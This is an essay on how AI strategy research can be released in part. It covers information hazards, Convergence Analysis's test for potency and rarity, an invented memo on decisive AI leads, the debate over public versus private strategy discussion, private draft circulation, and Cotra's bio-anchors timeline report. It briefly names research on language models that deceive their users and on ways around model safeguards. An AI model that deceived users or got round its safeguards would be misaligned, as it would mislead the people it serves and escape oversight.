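# Between publishing and secrecy: ways to release AI strategy research in part

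## What AI strategy research is and how it can be released in part

AI strategy research is high-level research on how best to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Strategy researchers study who is likely to build the most powerful systems, how soon, and what governments or companies could do to make the result less dangerous, whereas a technical researcher might study why a language model deceives its users. Researchers publish much of this strategy work as reports, academic papers and blog posts. They keep some of it in private documents because they worry about what certain readers would do with it, and they release some of it late or with parts missing.

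The definition adapts one that Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson proposed in a 2019 post. They define strategy research as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal" and place it between values research and tactics research. Values research concerns what to care about. Strategy research takes the resulting goal, such as lowering existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), and looks for the plan that would best reach it. Tactics research concerns how to carry out one piece of that plan. They acknowledge that the line between strategy and tactics is not sharp, and they prefer a broad definition of strategy research that includes finding out the facts a plan depends on.

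On that broad reading, AI strategy research takes many forms. A common one is the timeline forecast, an estimate of when AI will reach some level of ability. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that estimates have shortened quickly since then, and that many people now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a decade. AGI here means AI at least as proficient as the best humans at most cognitive tasks.

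Their own paper is of another kind, an analysis of a race between states. They argue that if the United States races China to AGI, it could lose, the race could start a war, or humanity could lose control of the winner's AGI.

Some AI strategy research plans how to influence governments. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want states to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. One of the roughly 400 research questions they list is how to get buy-in from the actors who would have to build it. A detailed answer would be close to tactics, because it would name people and the arguments to use with them.

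### Ideas that do harm

The terms for this danger come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genome of a lethal virus. With an idea hazard, the general idea is enough, because a competent reader can work out the details. Bostrom's example is using a fission reaction to make a bomb.

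An attention hazard comes from drawing notice to something already known. Bostrom takes this hazard seriously because someone who wants to do harm has to find effective methods among countless possible ones. When defenders talk mostly about viral attacks, they tell that person where to look, even if every fact they mention has been in print for years.

Idea and attention hazards matter more for strategy than data hazards do, because a strategy paper seldom contains anything like a genome. It contains claims, such as that AGI is close, that whoever gets there first wins, or that a particular ministry is the one to persuade. Anyone who believes such a claim and is in a position to act can use it without a laboratory. Claims are also harder to edit out than data. An author can cut a gene sequence from a virology paper and still have a paper, but if the hazard is the thesis, there may be little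 left to publish.

The race between states is the clearest case. Some writers have argued that the first state to reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could take over the world. Rendall and colleagues think this prospect alone is enough to risk an arms race. They also report that the race narrative has already spread in Washington. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has proclaimed that whoever wins AI wins. These examples are good evidence that the idea can influence officials, but Rendall and colleagues do not trace either to a particular piece of research, so they are weak evidence that strategy researchers had that influence.

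(There is a wrinkle in the definition. Bostrom restricts information hazards to true information, and strategy researchers often do not know whether their claims are true. A mistaken estimate that a small lead is decisive could start the same race as a correct one.)

Rozendal and colleagues name three ways strategy research can do harm, one of which is information hazards. These include the discovery of new routes to catastrophe, which might inspire malicious or careless people, and plans that become known to someone with conflicting goals, who can then block them. They advise against publicly identifying such conflicts unless the other party already knows about you and your plans.

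Their second harm is confusion. Bad research makes good research harder to find, and research that exaggerates how uncertain everything is can hold back careful actors while careless ones take the lead. The third is waste. Money and talent go into projects that change nothing, and it is hard to tell which ones, even afterwards.

They nonetheless think strategy research is less likely to cause direct harm than tactical advice or immediate action, because its recommendations are general and leave time for correction. This argument is reasonable for confusion but weak for idea hazards, where the general idea is itself the danger. The remedies for these risks also conflict, since an author worried about confusion and waste wants more readers to catch mistakes and say when a project is pointless, while an author worried about hazards wants fewer.

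### A test for when to worry

In 2020, Convergence Analysis, an organisation that works on AI strategy, published a test for deciding which documents need careful thought before release, because worrying about every document would paralyse the field. In the first step, an author can publish without further checks if the information has nothing to do with advanced technologies or catastrophic risks.

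Otherwise, the author asks how potent the information is, meaning how many people it could affect, how strongly and for how long. If potency is low, there is again no need to worry. If it is high, the author asks how few others already have the information or would soon find it anyway (its counterfactual rarity). Information is rarer when finding it takes specialised knowledge or counterintuitive reasoning, and less rare when people have strong incentives to find and share it.

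The knowledge that nuclear weapons are possible is among the most potent information there is, but everyone has it. Hiding it would achieve nothing, so the useful responses are to control nuclear materials and build norms against the weapons, which Convergence Analysis calls implementation-related responses. By contrast, a new way to engineer a virus is both potent and rare. Its author should think hard about the hazard and consider information-related responses, which govern whether and how the information develops and spreads.

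The test is weakest at the rarity step. Bostrom calls it a mistake to suppose that an idea in the public domain can do no further harm, and Convergence Analysis gives an example. Someone reads about a technology in academic journals and warns national security officials about it. The officials would never have opened the journals, and now the technology is more likely to end up as a weapon. The information was rare among people with the power to build weapons, even though specialists knew it. An author has to judge rarity among the people who could act on the information, which is easy to get wrong from inside a field. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, warns in its digest of this literature against assuming that what you know is widely known. It mentions the poisoning of Tylenol capsules, which had long been feasible and then happened in a cluster once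 it was publicized.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, have a different objection. Writing about technical AI research, they argue that authors should consider whether a would-be attacker would get the knowledge without the publication, either by discovering it independently or by hearing it from other attackers. But they think authors should not take into account that another researcher will soon publish the same thing, or that existing papers already contain most of it. Authors should instead ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field", they argue. Otherwise, if every author excuses a small contribution by pointing to the others, together they can reveal something that no single author would have.

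A reader's comment under the Convergence Analysis post quotes a 2017 podcast in which the AI researcher Andrew Critch discussed how small a risk is worth a second thought. If a forecasting group finds good evidence that AGI will be possible within ten years, Critch advised, it should ask a few trusted people before writing a blog post about it. Small risks add up across people. If 100 people each have an idea with a 1% chance of causing human extinction, each can reasonably feel that their own idea is probably fine, but the probability that at least one of the ideas causes extinction is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, if the chances are independent. Critch also cautioned people inclined to hold back not to assume that nobody else will make the same prediction. Around 2010, he had friends who were sure that no one in government would notice superintelligence within the decade, and then Barack Obama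 discussed it in an interview.

### An invented memo

In a hypothetical case, a researcher at a small think tank writes a memo estimating how large a lead in AI would give a state decisive power over its rivals. The memo has three parts: the estimate (nine months, a figure invented for this example), the model behind it, and a list of officials to brief first, with the arguments most likely to work on each.

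The memo plainly gets past the filter. Its potency depends on who believes it. An official in the leading state might decide that a nine-month lead is within reach and push for a race. An official in the trailing state might decide that there are nine months left to catch up or to sabotage the leader. If the memo's answer had been ten years, publishing it might have calmed both of them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in roughly that direction in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), saying that a decisive advantage may take a substantial lead, which may be hard to establish, partly because present cybersecurity cannot stop states from stealing models. So the memo's potency is high, but whether it does good or harm depends on a result that the researcher did not have when the work began.

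The general idea that a lead in AI could bring a large advantage is already common. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that if AI improves explosively "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive", and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes this line. The AI company Anthropic has publicly described a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 as "enormously advantageous". *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) states the assumption that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and argues that a race to build it is self-defeating.

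The nearest real counterpart is RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), which models when an early lead in AGI turns into lasting economic dominance. In some of the simulated economies, technology spreads and the lead fades, while in others feedback passes a threshold and even a modest lead compounds until the follower can hardly compete. The follower does best by acting while the gap is still small. The memo's author might hesitate to publish such a finding, but this one is free to read. Barnett and Scher also openly call for work on how to measure the American lead and what a decisive advantage would look like.

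The memo's thesis has already been published several times, so as an idea hazard it fails the rarity step. The worked estimate is rarer, because it attaches a definite number to a model that a sceptical official could check. "Nine months" is also short enough to repeat in a meeting, which makes it an attention hazard even if the underlying idea is old. The list of officials is the rarest part because nobody else has it, and opponents of the plan could use it to reach those officials first.

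Shevlane and Dafoe would say that the existing literature should not reassure the memo's author. Their rule is persuasive for papers that do not exist yet, but less persuasive for a report that RAND has already published, since a norm about future releases cannot undo its publication. Either way, each part of the memo needs its own decision. The thesis could probably be released now, the estimate needs more thought, and the list should stay private.

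### Between sharing and silence

For information that is both potent and rare, Convergence Analysis lists responses in rough order of severity:

1. Share the information in full, having judged the risks acceptable.
2. Finish the work but hold it back, either for good or until a later decision.
3. Spend longer thinking about the risks.
4. Frame it to lower the risk, for instance with dry academic language and no military drama.
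5. Share only part of it, after checking that readers could not reconstruct the rest.
6. Share it with only some people, such as a few experienced colleagues or the relevant authorities.
7. Drop the line of research.
8. Watch for others who are approaching the same idea, and warn them.
9. Make it less likely that others get there, by destroying notes or no longer recommending the reading that led to the idea.

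An author can combine these options, or start cautiously and share more later. The reverse rarely works, because nobody can un-share a document. Two further responses are not part of the ranking: developing countermeasures, and improving the judgement of the people who might receive the information. Convergence Analysis acknowledges that the list doesn't include rules for choosing among its items.

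Bostrom is more relaxed, writing that in many cases the best response is to do nothing, because the benefits of information may far outweigh the hazard. Sometimes the danger comes from having only part of the information, and the remedy is to provide more. This could be true of the memo, since releasing "nine months" without the conditions under which the model produces it might do more damage than releasing the whole document.

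Most of the options between full publication and silence fall under five practices. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, distinguish what an author releases, when, and to whom, and treat who decides as a further question. These distinctions are a convenient way to tell the five practices apart.

| Option | What changes | Applied to the memo |
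|---|---|---|
| Private circulation | Who can read it | The author sends it to a dozen chosen researchers |
| Delayed release | When it comes out | The author holds it until a date, or until some condition is met |
| Redaction | What it contains | The author publishes the thesis and model without the list of officials |
| Pre-publication review | Who decides | Someone else judges whether it should appear, and in what form |
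| Nondisclosed-by-default | Which choice needs a reason | It stays internal unless someone makes the case for release |

Review is meant to guard against the unilateralist's curse, which arises when many people can each release something alone, so the one who most overrates its value decides for everyone. The best-known example of nondisclosure by default is the policy that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, adopted in 2018. Researchers can also combine these options, for example by having a reviewer who can recommend a delay, or by publishing a redacted version and keeping the complete one private.

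Ways of releasing research in part can be compared on three criteria. The first is feedback, which covers how much competent criticism the work gets, how varied the critics are, and whether the criticism arrives early enough to change anything. A dozen friendly colleagues might find an arithmetic error in the memo's model but miss a bad assumption they all share.

Research has influence if someone decides differently because of it. Rozendal and colleagues point out that information has value only if it eventually affects the world, and that consequences are hard to trace to a particular project. Counting readers is therefore a poor way to measure influence, since a memo that three people read might change a policy and a famous report might change nothing.

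Hazard is how much harm the work does, or makes more likely, compared with publishing it in full. A restriction lowers the hazard only by keeping the information from people who would misuse it and would not have got it some other way. A restriction can also raise the hazard because, as Bostrom notes, an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. Existing frameworks are of limited help here. Shevlane and Dafoe, for example, deal with deliberate misuse and expressly set aside structural risks such as military instability, which is the main risk with the memo.

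The memo's influence is hard to separate from its hazard, because most of the officials who could use it to prevent a race could also start one.

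## The case for public discussion and the claim that it does net harm

The partial options are compromises between two views about whether strategy research should happen in public at all. People argued for both views in 2019 in the comments on Rozendal and colleagues' post about strategy research on LessWrong, a public forum where many people concerned about AI risk write. The post urged researchers to share strategic ideas in blog posts, even ideas too rough for an academic journal, unless they posed information hazards, but some readers thought this was bad advice.

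### A public discussion beside the private one

Wei Dai, an independent researcher, had heard that people at places like OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, were doing a "fair bit" of AI strategy work in private Google Docs. He was not part of those conversations and, judging by the post's acknowledgements, neither were its authors. People in that position could try to get invited, push for the existing discussion to move to a public forum, or start a separate public discussion. Wei Dai guessed that the last option would be best if there were enough people and money and information hazards were not an issue. He argued that different ways of doing research have different biases, so a field that uses several is less likely to have blind spots.

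This argument holds even if public discussion catches fewer errors than private discussion, as long as the two don't all miss the same errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that a document's private readers would miss 30% of its serious errors and a public forum would miss 50%. If the two groups' misses are unrelated, only 15% of the errors get past both, but the figure stays at 30% if the forum misses everything that the private readers miss. A weak critic with an unusual background can therefore be more useful than a second strong critic with the same training as the first.

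But the errors that a public group finds also have to reach the private one. Wei Dai had been posting strategic ideas publicly and had received little engagement from people who work on strategy professionally. He couldn't tell whether they didn't follow the forum or didn't feel comfortable discussing such things there. David Kristoffersson, who co-wrote the post, presumed it was a bit of both and attributed much of it to incentives and habits. Someone at OpenAI or the Oxford institute already has colleagues who can give quick feedback. Kristoffersson's ideal was a set of semi-independent teams that could explore different questions and still learn from one another. He thought ten active people could keep up a lively public discussion.

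Another of the post's authors made a broader case for openness, arguing that public discussion exposes ideas to a wider range of criticism, lets outsiders learn enough to contribute later, and makes it easier for unaffiliated people to produce and share work. Like the thread's other defenders of openness, though, this author favored only partial release. The author wanted a clearer policy on hazards and a private place for hazardous material, which an existing draft-sharing network could provide. The author believed that more strategy research should be public than private, but added that a better understanding of information hazards might change this belief drastically.

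Wei Dai gave Bitcoin and updateless decision theory, an account of rational choice that he proposed, as examples of what open discussion can produce. Both came out of informal online forums. In *Forum participation as a research strategy*, he reports that his best ideas came from taking part in mailing lists and forums. This is decent evidence that informal public discussion can produce original work, but weaker evidence about strategy, since neither example is strategy research. *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs*, also by Dai, describes how much discussion private drafts attract.

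### "If it is good, it will run into infohazards"

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, replied that public strategy work probably does more harm than good on average. Kulveit wrote that good work "will run into infohazards" and bad work will create confusion, and expected prudent funders not to want a parallel public discussion. Another commenter thought strategy research was most likely to increase risks through attention hazards, and so declined to discuss the details in public.

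That refusal is consistent with believing the examples are too dangerous to publish, but it means everyone else has to take the hazard on trust. Kulveit appealed to experience without describing any of it. Another reader had a similar difficulty with private research, and asked what its success would look like from outside. They saw few signs of it, and suspected that either nobody was doing the research or it was failing.

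The argument also leaves something out, which is easier to see in symbols. Let *p* be the chance that a public piece of work is good, *G* the benefit of a good piece, *H* the harm it does as an information hazard, and *C* the harm that a bad piece does by confusing people. The expected value of a public piece is then

*p*(*G* − *H*) − (1 − *p*)*C*

Kulveit gives reasons to think that *H* and *C* are above zero, but says nothing about *G*. If half of public work is good, and *H* is 2 and *C* is 1 on some invented scale, then public work does harm on average when *G* is below 3 and good when it is above 3. Someone could therefore accept both halves of Kulveit's argument and still favour publishing, if they think *G* is large enough.

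The other quantities are open to dispute too. Bad private work also confuses its readers. There may be fewer of them, but they may include a minister, and fewer people can correct the work. So *C* should count only the extra confusion that comes from being public. And *p* isn't fixed, because the main claim for openness is that criticism improves the work, whereas Kulveit's argument treats its quality as settled before outsiders read it.

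If good strategy work means work that can change what powerful people do, it is hazardous almost by definition, because it is potent in Convergence Analysis's sense and potent information could do harm in the wrong hands. But this doesn't show that discussing it publicly does net harm. Rozendal replied that the claim of net harm was very strong, and that strategy research covers more than how to deal with other agents. A plan for outmanoeuvring an opponent works less well if the opponent reads it, but a study of how to divide money between AI risk and pandemic risk has no obvious opponent.

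### Public results from private processes

Rozendal asked whether Kulveit would count two well-known works as harmful: *The Unilateralist's Curse*, the paper that introduced the term, and Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report which argues that advanced AI may arrive as a collection of services rather than a single all-purpose agent. Kristoffersson had made a similar argument in reply to Wei Dai. He argued that if people can publicly discuss Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, they can also publicly discuss the non-hazardous parts of strategy.

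Kulveit answered that Rozendal's examples did not count as public. Kulveit wrote that a "nonpublic process" can produce good public outcomes, and asked whether anyone could see a public discussion leading to Drexler's report.

This changes the claim. Kulveit originally objected to what happens when people read strategy work, and readers can misuse or misunderstand Drexler's report however he wrote it. If the report did more good than harm, then the benefits of publishing good strategy work can outweigh its hazards. Kulveit's answer avoids this conclusion by using "public" to describe how the work was produced instead of the finished work. Any successful publication with private drafts then counts in favour of privacy, and almost every serious document has private drafts, so the argument assumes what it set out to show.

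Whether a work came from a private process depends partly on how far back one looks. In his 2017 paper on openness in AI, Bostrom thanks 21 people for comments and help, including all three founders of DeepMind, so by Kulveit's standard the paper presumably came from a private process. But people were openly discussing superintelligent AI on some of the mailing lists that Wei Dai credits, such as SL4, years before Bostrom's book.

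Kulveit's question about Drexler's report is also weaker than it sounds. Many of the people best placed to write such a report were already talking to each other in private, and professionals rarely joined the public discussion, so it is not very surprising that no such report had come out of it.

Rozendal said that the two counterexamples had positive expected value, but nobody in the thread traced their effects. *Superintelligence* is even harder to judge because it may have helped spread the race narrative that worries Rendall and colleagues. The examples make it implausible that good public strategy work always does net harm, but they don't show how often it is beneficial.

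Kulveit's distinction between a public process and a public result is still useful. In a public process, people post half-formed ideas that nobody has checked for hazards, so a dangerous one might appear in a comment thread. When a private process leads to a public result, someone can remove a hazardous passage before release. But outside critics then see the work only after the author has largely made up their mind. Newcomers can learn from the finished document, but they had no chance to shape it and don't see the ideas that the author tried and dropped. Kulveit's argument is therefore a reasonable case for working on hazardous topics in private, but a poor one for keeping the results of strategy research private in general. When the topic is harmless, a private stage has few hazards to catch and still shuts people out.

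### Openness about what

The thread mostly treats strategy research as a single category. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) separates several kinds of openness and reaches a different conclusion about each. He is writing about AI developers, so his conclusions don't transfer directly to think tanks, but his reasons often do.

He is most worried about openness in science and source code. In the short run it spreads useful technology, but in the long run it could make the race to build advanced AI so close that the leader can't pause for safety work without losing the lead. The danger is smaller while advanced AI is still far off, because anything a developer releases now would have spread anyway by the final stage of the race. A developer could therefore start open and close later. But openness is partly a promise to share the benefits of AI, and that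 promise isn't credible if the developer can reverse the policy.

By contrast, Bostrom writes that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", at least if it doesn't reveal too much else. One of his reasons is that developers can delude themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on abilities. If so, outside critics are especially valuable for safety. They seem even more valuable for strategy, where a plan to prevent a war over AGI may get no real test until the crisis comes. Bostrom makes an exception for an unusually altruistic and safety-minded group, whose focus could suffer if less conscientious outsiders joined in. The members of a private strategy circle might well believe they are such a group, but they would have trouble checking this without outsiders.

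Bostrom generally welcomes openness about values, goals and governance structures. Such openness helps projects whose goals appeal to many people, and it gives rivals who expect to gain from a project's success less reason to cut corners to beat it. An author who separates ends from means can be open in this way and still follow Rozendal and colleagues' advice to keep quiet about conflicts. For example, the invented memo's author could state that the aim is to avoid a race and still keep the list of officials private.

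Much strategy research, including timeline forecasts, falls under what Bostrom calls capabilities and expectations, where he finds that openness has mixed effects. Better foresight helps societies prepare, but in some models it makes the AI race worse. It also helps governments see when to take over a leading AI project, which is good or bad depending on who would otherwise control the technology.

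He notes that some people might disclose such information only to audiences they consider constructive. Technocrats may fear that a wide debate would produce more anger than understanding, as they think happened with genetically modified crops in Europe. Supporters of direct democracy may answer that the issues are too important to leave to programmers, executives and officials. The two sides disagree partly about who should decide, and a better estimate of the hazard would not settle that.

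### Closed doors at AI companies

*On closed-door AI safety research* (2025) makes a more recent case for openness, about technical safety research inside the leading AI companies. It draws on published accounts and on conversations with current and former employees. Its author is convinced that these companies keep some safety research internal, but is much less sure why. Some of the reasons may be mundane, such as the time it takes to write a paper.

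The post argues that, whatever the reason, companies end up repeating each other's work, and outsiders have to guess what has already been done. An outside researcher may avoid an obvious topic, assuming that a company is already working on it, and then nobody works on it. Wei Dai had much the same problem with strategy because he could not see what the private documents already covered.

The post concedes that some research should stay private, such as ways around the safeguards on released models and safety results that would also make AI more capable. It also says there is a case for briefly holding back preliminary findings that people would probably misread as cause for alarm. This concern is a narrower version of Kulveit's worry about confusion, with a milder remedy, because researchers can publish once they have checked the findings.

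This kind of caution is hard to tell from self-interest. A company may also keep research private to stay ahead of its competitors, or because describing an unsolved problem looks bad. Employees' accounts differ on how often this happens. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk. Steven Adler, who used to work there, reported pushback in several projects against publishing work that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said that approval to publish had become harder to get over the past few years, especially for policy work that describes a problem without offering a solution.

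These are a few anecdotes, mostly from one company. But the policy researcher's work is the closest to AI strategy, and the obstacle to publishing it has little to do with hazard. Strategy research has many unsolved problems, and a rule against publishing them would hold back harmless work that most needs outside help.

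## Circulating drafts to chosen readers

Strategy researchers often share private work as an online document that only certain people can open. Readers comment in the margin, and the author revises in response. Wei Dai saw most of this from outside, but authors sometimes invited him to comment on drafts about AI safety. He noticed that these drafts quickly drew long discussions, often with about ten times as many comments as a typical post on the Alignment Forum, a public site for AI alignment research. Many of the comments were substantial, and some came from people who almost never wrote in public. Yet much of what they wrote never reached the finished document. Wei Dai thought this was wasteful and asked on LessWrong why people preferred to work this way.

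The tenfold figure is a rough impression, and privacy probably doesn't account for all of it. Some of the comments only pointed out typos, which few people bother to do under a public post. Authors also tend to send round the work they care about most, while many forum posts interest hardly anyone. But the people who answered Wei Dai gave good reasons for preferring private drafts.

### Why people comment on drafts

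The fullest defence of private drafts came from an author who preferred and used them. This author usually knew who was likely to improve a piece of work, and expected comments to be worse on average if everyone could read it. Sending someone a draft also implies a promise to take their criticism seriously. Commenters on a public post have no such promise, so a careful critic may spend an hour on a reply that the author brushes off. A colleague can also catch an embarrassing mistake in a draft before it becomes public and people take screenshots of it.

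The same author wanted public criticism to be more adversarial. The idea was that a small group would refine early work while the stakes were low, and the writer would then publish the result, showing readers that they would stake their reputation on it. If the group missed a serious objection because its members think alike, the objection should come out in public, where each side can attack the strongest version of the other's argument. This defence of private circulation depends on eventual publication, because a draft that stays private gets only friendly criticism.

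Commenters have their own reasons to prefer private drafts. A member of the team that runs LessWrong wrote that people who represent an organisation, or who know partly secret things, can't chat freely in public because they have to think through the consequences of each remark. This applies to many of the people who know most about AI strategy, since they work for AI companies, governments or funders. Even people who don't have to protect an employer's reputation may find that an offhand public remark attracts critics who miss the point. They then have to argue about a side issue or look as if they are dodging it.

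Another participant found that writing a comment polished enough for a public forum took three to five times as long, so they often lost the motivation to write it. Among people who knew them, this participant could write that AIs might do some complicated series of things without anyone concluding that they were confident about it. In public they felt a strong urge to qualify every sentence of this kind, and much of strategy writing consists of such sentences.

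Other answers had more to do with software than privacy. In Google Docs, readers can comment on a particular sentence or suggest new wording, so the author can produce a second draft with little effort. A blogger has to collect the comments and find the energy to write a new version, which feels odd when the first is already published. Public drafts could have the same tools, and the LessWrong team was looking into it. But the defender of private drafts pointed out that people circulated them before Google Docs existed, and thought the important thing was the author's control over who read them.

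The LessWrong team member also described a use of drafts that suits strategy particularly well. Andrew Critch had long encouraged people to write down their plans, show them to one or two readers as a sanity check, and then look for a few more with different perspectives. If the plan needs several people to carry it out, they can be among its readers. By the time the document is finished, they have corrected their own parts and are largely committed to doing them. A public post could collect the same corrections, but it would be poorly suited to recruiting a team.

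### Comments that nobody else sees

The defender of private drafts didn't think losing the comments was a serious problem, because a commenter can always repeat a good point in public. Someone replied that in practice people don't, and that occasionally asking them to would not change their incentives. *The problem with Google Docs*, by one of the people who built the original product, makes the related complaint that documents become separated from the conversations about them, and that this is part of why good information on fast-moving topics such as AI is so hard to find.

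Private comments on a draft can still be published later if the draft's author agrees. *Comments on OpenAI's planning for AGI and beyond* began as private comments on a draft by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. After Altman published the final version, the commenter posted the comments alongside the draft passages and the finished text, so that readers could see what had changed. The commenter redacted some draft passages that Altman asked to keep private.

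The defender considers it a bigger drawback that some people who could give or use this kind of criticism never get into a circle where it happens. The proposed remedy was for members to look out for outsiders who write good public comments and send them the next draft. The reply was again that people could do this but generally don't. The remedy also works less well as private circulation spreads, because members who have moved their discussions into private documents have less reason to read the forums where they might notice an outsider.

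One participant found private drafts more stressful than public threads because a dumb comment might end their invitations. They would then miss whole arguments, since many drafts are published much later or not at all. They had seen a couple of important drafts, still unpublished at the time, only because they found out about them by accident and asked. This significantly changed the view of the LessWrong team member, who had thought of private documents as the safer place to talk and now suspected that they were safer mostly for the author. At least one other person had the same feeling, though only mildly. Someone suggested letting readers comment anonymously or so that only the author could see, which might help.

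The fear of losing invitations probably softens some criticism, since a reader who wants to see the next draft has a reason to correct the arithmetic but not question the premise. But the same fear is the main reason drafts stay private when nobody has signed anything, because a reader who forwards one can expect not to receive another. It only deters people who want to keep receiving drafts, and it weakens as the group grows and leaks become harder to trace. An author who wants hundreds of readers needs another way to enforce the terms.

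### Cotra's draft: an open link and a request

Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) reached far more readers, with much less control over its circulation. Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, and her report tried to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. She defined this as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles about every two and a half years instead of every 25.

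Some chosen readers saw Cotra's draft report first. David Roodman, who had built his own model of world economic growth, reviewed it in April 2020. In September, Cotra posted a link on LessWrong to a folder that anyone could open, and asked for feedback. She also asked people not to share the report widely "in a low-bandwidth way", for example by posting its key graphs on Facebook or Twitter, because its conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view and it might well contain errors. Many of the numbers were still in flux, and she hadn't fully incorporated some comments.

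Neither reason is about information hazards. Cotra was worried about what Rozendal and colleagues call confusion, so it made sense to let everyone read 169 pages while discouraging them from passing on one graph. But she had to rely on readers' goodwill, because she had no list of who had opened the folder and no next draft to withhold from anyone who ignored her request.

Whether readers followed the request depends on how strictly one reads it. The first listed post that links to the *Draft report on AI timelines* is a forecasting newsletter from 13 days after the release. Two weeks later, a newsletter on AI alignment put the forecast in its title. A careful summary in a specialist newsletter is arguably not what Cotra meant by low bandwidth, and she posted the draft on a second forum herself that December, with the same request. By 2022, though, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*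 had explained the report on a popular blog, and a forum post had the title "Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040". That title is very low-bandwidth because it reduces the forecast to two dates, although it concerned an update that Cotra had published openly.

Her attempt to keep the draft separate from her employer's views was less successful. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* treats her estimate as the centre of the foundation's position on timelines in 2020. Its author recalls the foundation's staff saying in person that the estimate was representative. If that recollection is right, readers who took the estimate as the foundation's view despite the disclaimer were roughly correct.

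### What the readers found

Cotra did get feedback from readers, one of whom called the report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines and wanted every discussion of the subject to start from its framework. In 2021 she told Daniel Filan on his AI alignment podcast that almost all the criticism concerned the weights her model gave to the biological anchors.

An anchor is a guess, based on biology, at how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI. Cotra used six. The lowest is the computation that a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and the highest is the computation performed by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past. Three in the middle assume a neural network roughly the size of a brain, and range from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations. She weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it, then estimated when a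 developer could afford that much computation, given trends in spending, hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency.

She agreed that the weights were the most subjective part. But she had tried weighting every anchor equally, and the median date barely moved, though the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years changed a good deal.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander returned to the forecast. He judged that Cotra's median, in the early 2050s, was about twenty years too late, and that the weights contributed little to the error. The main mistake was her assumption that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors in the same direction, her numbers implied that effective computation (the amount available, adjusted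 for better algorithms) would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

A simplified version of the model shows how much this matters. If effective computation grows by a factor *g* each year, and training a transformative AI takes 10ᴰ times what is available now, the wait in years is

*T* = *D* / log₁₀ *g*

Closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at *g* = 3.6 and about 12 at *g* = 10.7. Correcting only the algorithmic figure, from 1.3 to 3.0, raises *g* to about 8.3 and shortens the wait to 13 years, which accounts for nearly all of the difference. Cotra's own growth rates vary over time, so these are not her dates. Alexander cites a fuller calculation by John Crox, who put recent data into Tom Davidson's later version of the model and moved the date from 2043 to 2030.

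A reader could have challenged this number in 2020, and Cotra expected many readers to want to change it. She wrote in the draft that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Her main source was a paper on image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. That is an improvement of about 68% a year, still far too slow, and she then assumed slower progress because she thought a transformative task would be harder to optimise.

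Few of them seem to have taken up the invitation. In April 2020, Roodman mainly criticised the draft's "ecumenical" approach of combining different ways of estimating the same thing. A blogger called Nostalgebraist did point out publicly that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers, but only as an aside in an argument about hardware. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had two more years of data when he correctly predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it treated such quantities as fixed numbers rather than ranges.

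This is a mixed result for open circulation. Outsiders came closest to finding the error, but most of the public criticism addressed a part of the model that mattered little, and nobody persuaded Cotra to change the number in time. Publishing the model and its caveats had a clearer benefit later, when people with no connection to Open Philanthropy could put in new figures and see which assumption had failed. They were still doing so in 2026, when Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relayed a point about Cotra's estimates from a commenter, David Schneider-Joseph, that Alexander had never heard before. At least one set of private comments also became public, though it took more than two years. Roodman's review joined a folder of public reviews in September 2022.

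Alexander concludes that the framework was good and one input was bad. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, posted three days later, argues that the method itself failed. Multiplying rough guesses can work well. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two in random directions, the errors partly cancel, and the answer is typically off by a factor of less than five. But every guess must have some connection to the facts. Nematodes account for over 90% of the computation in Cotra's evolution anchor, which the post cites as a sign that her procedure was no longer connected to the question. Alexander replies, in effect, that the extreme anchors cancel out. His critic is not reassured, and compares this to an economist whose forecast allows for both the Second Coming and the arrival of aliens.

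The recalculation supports Alexander, since replacing a few growth rates wouldn't fix a model that was nonsense throughout. But it doesn't settle the question, because Crox knew what had happened since 2020 and the new date of 2030 is still a forecast.

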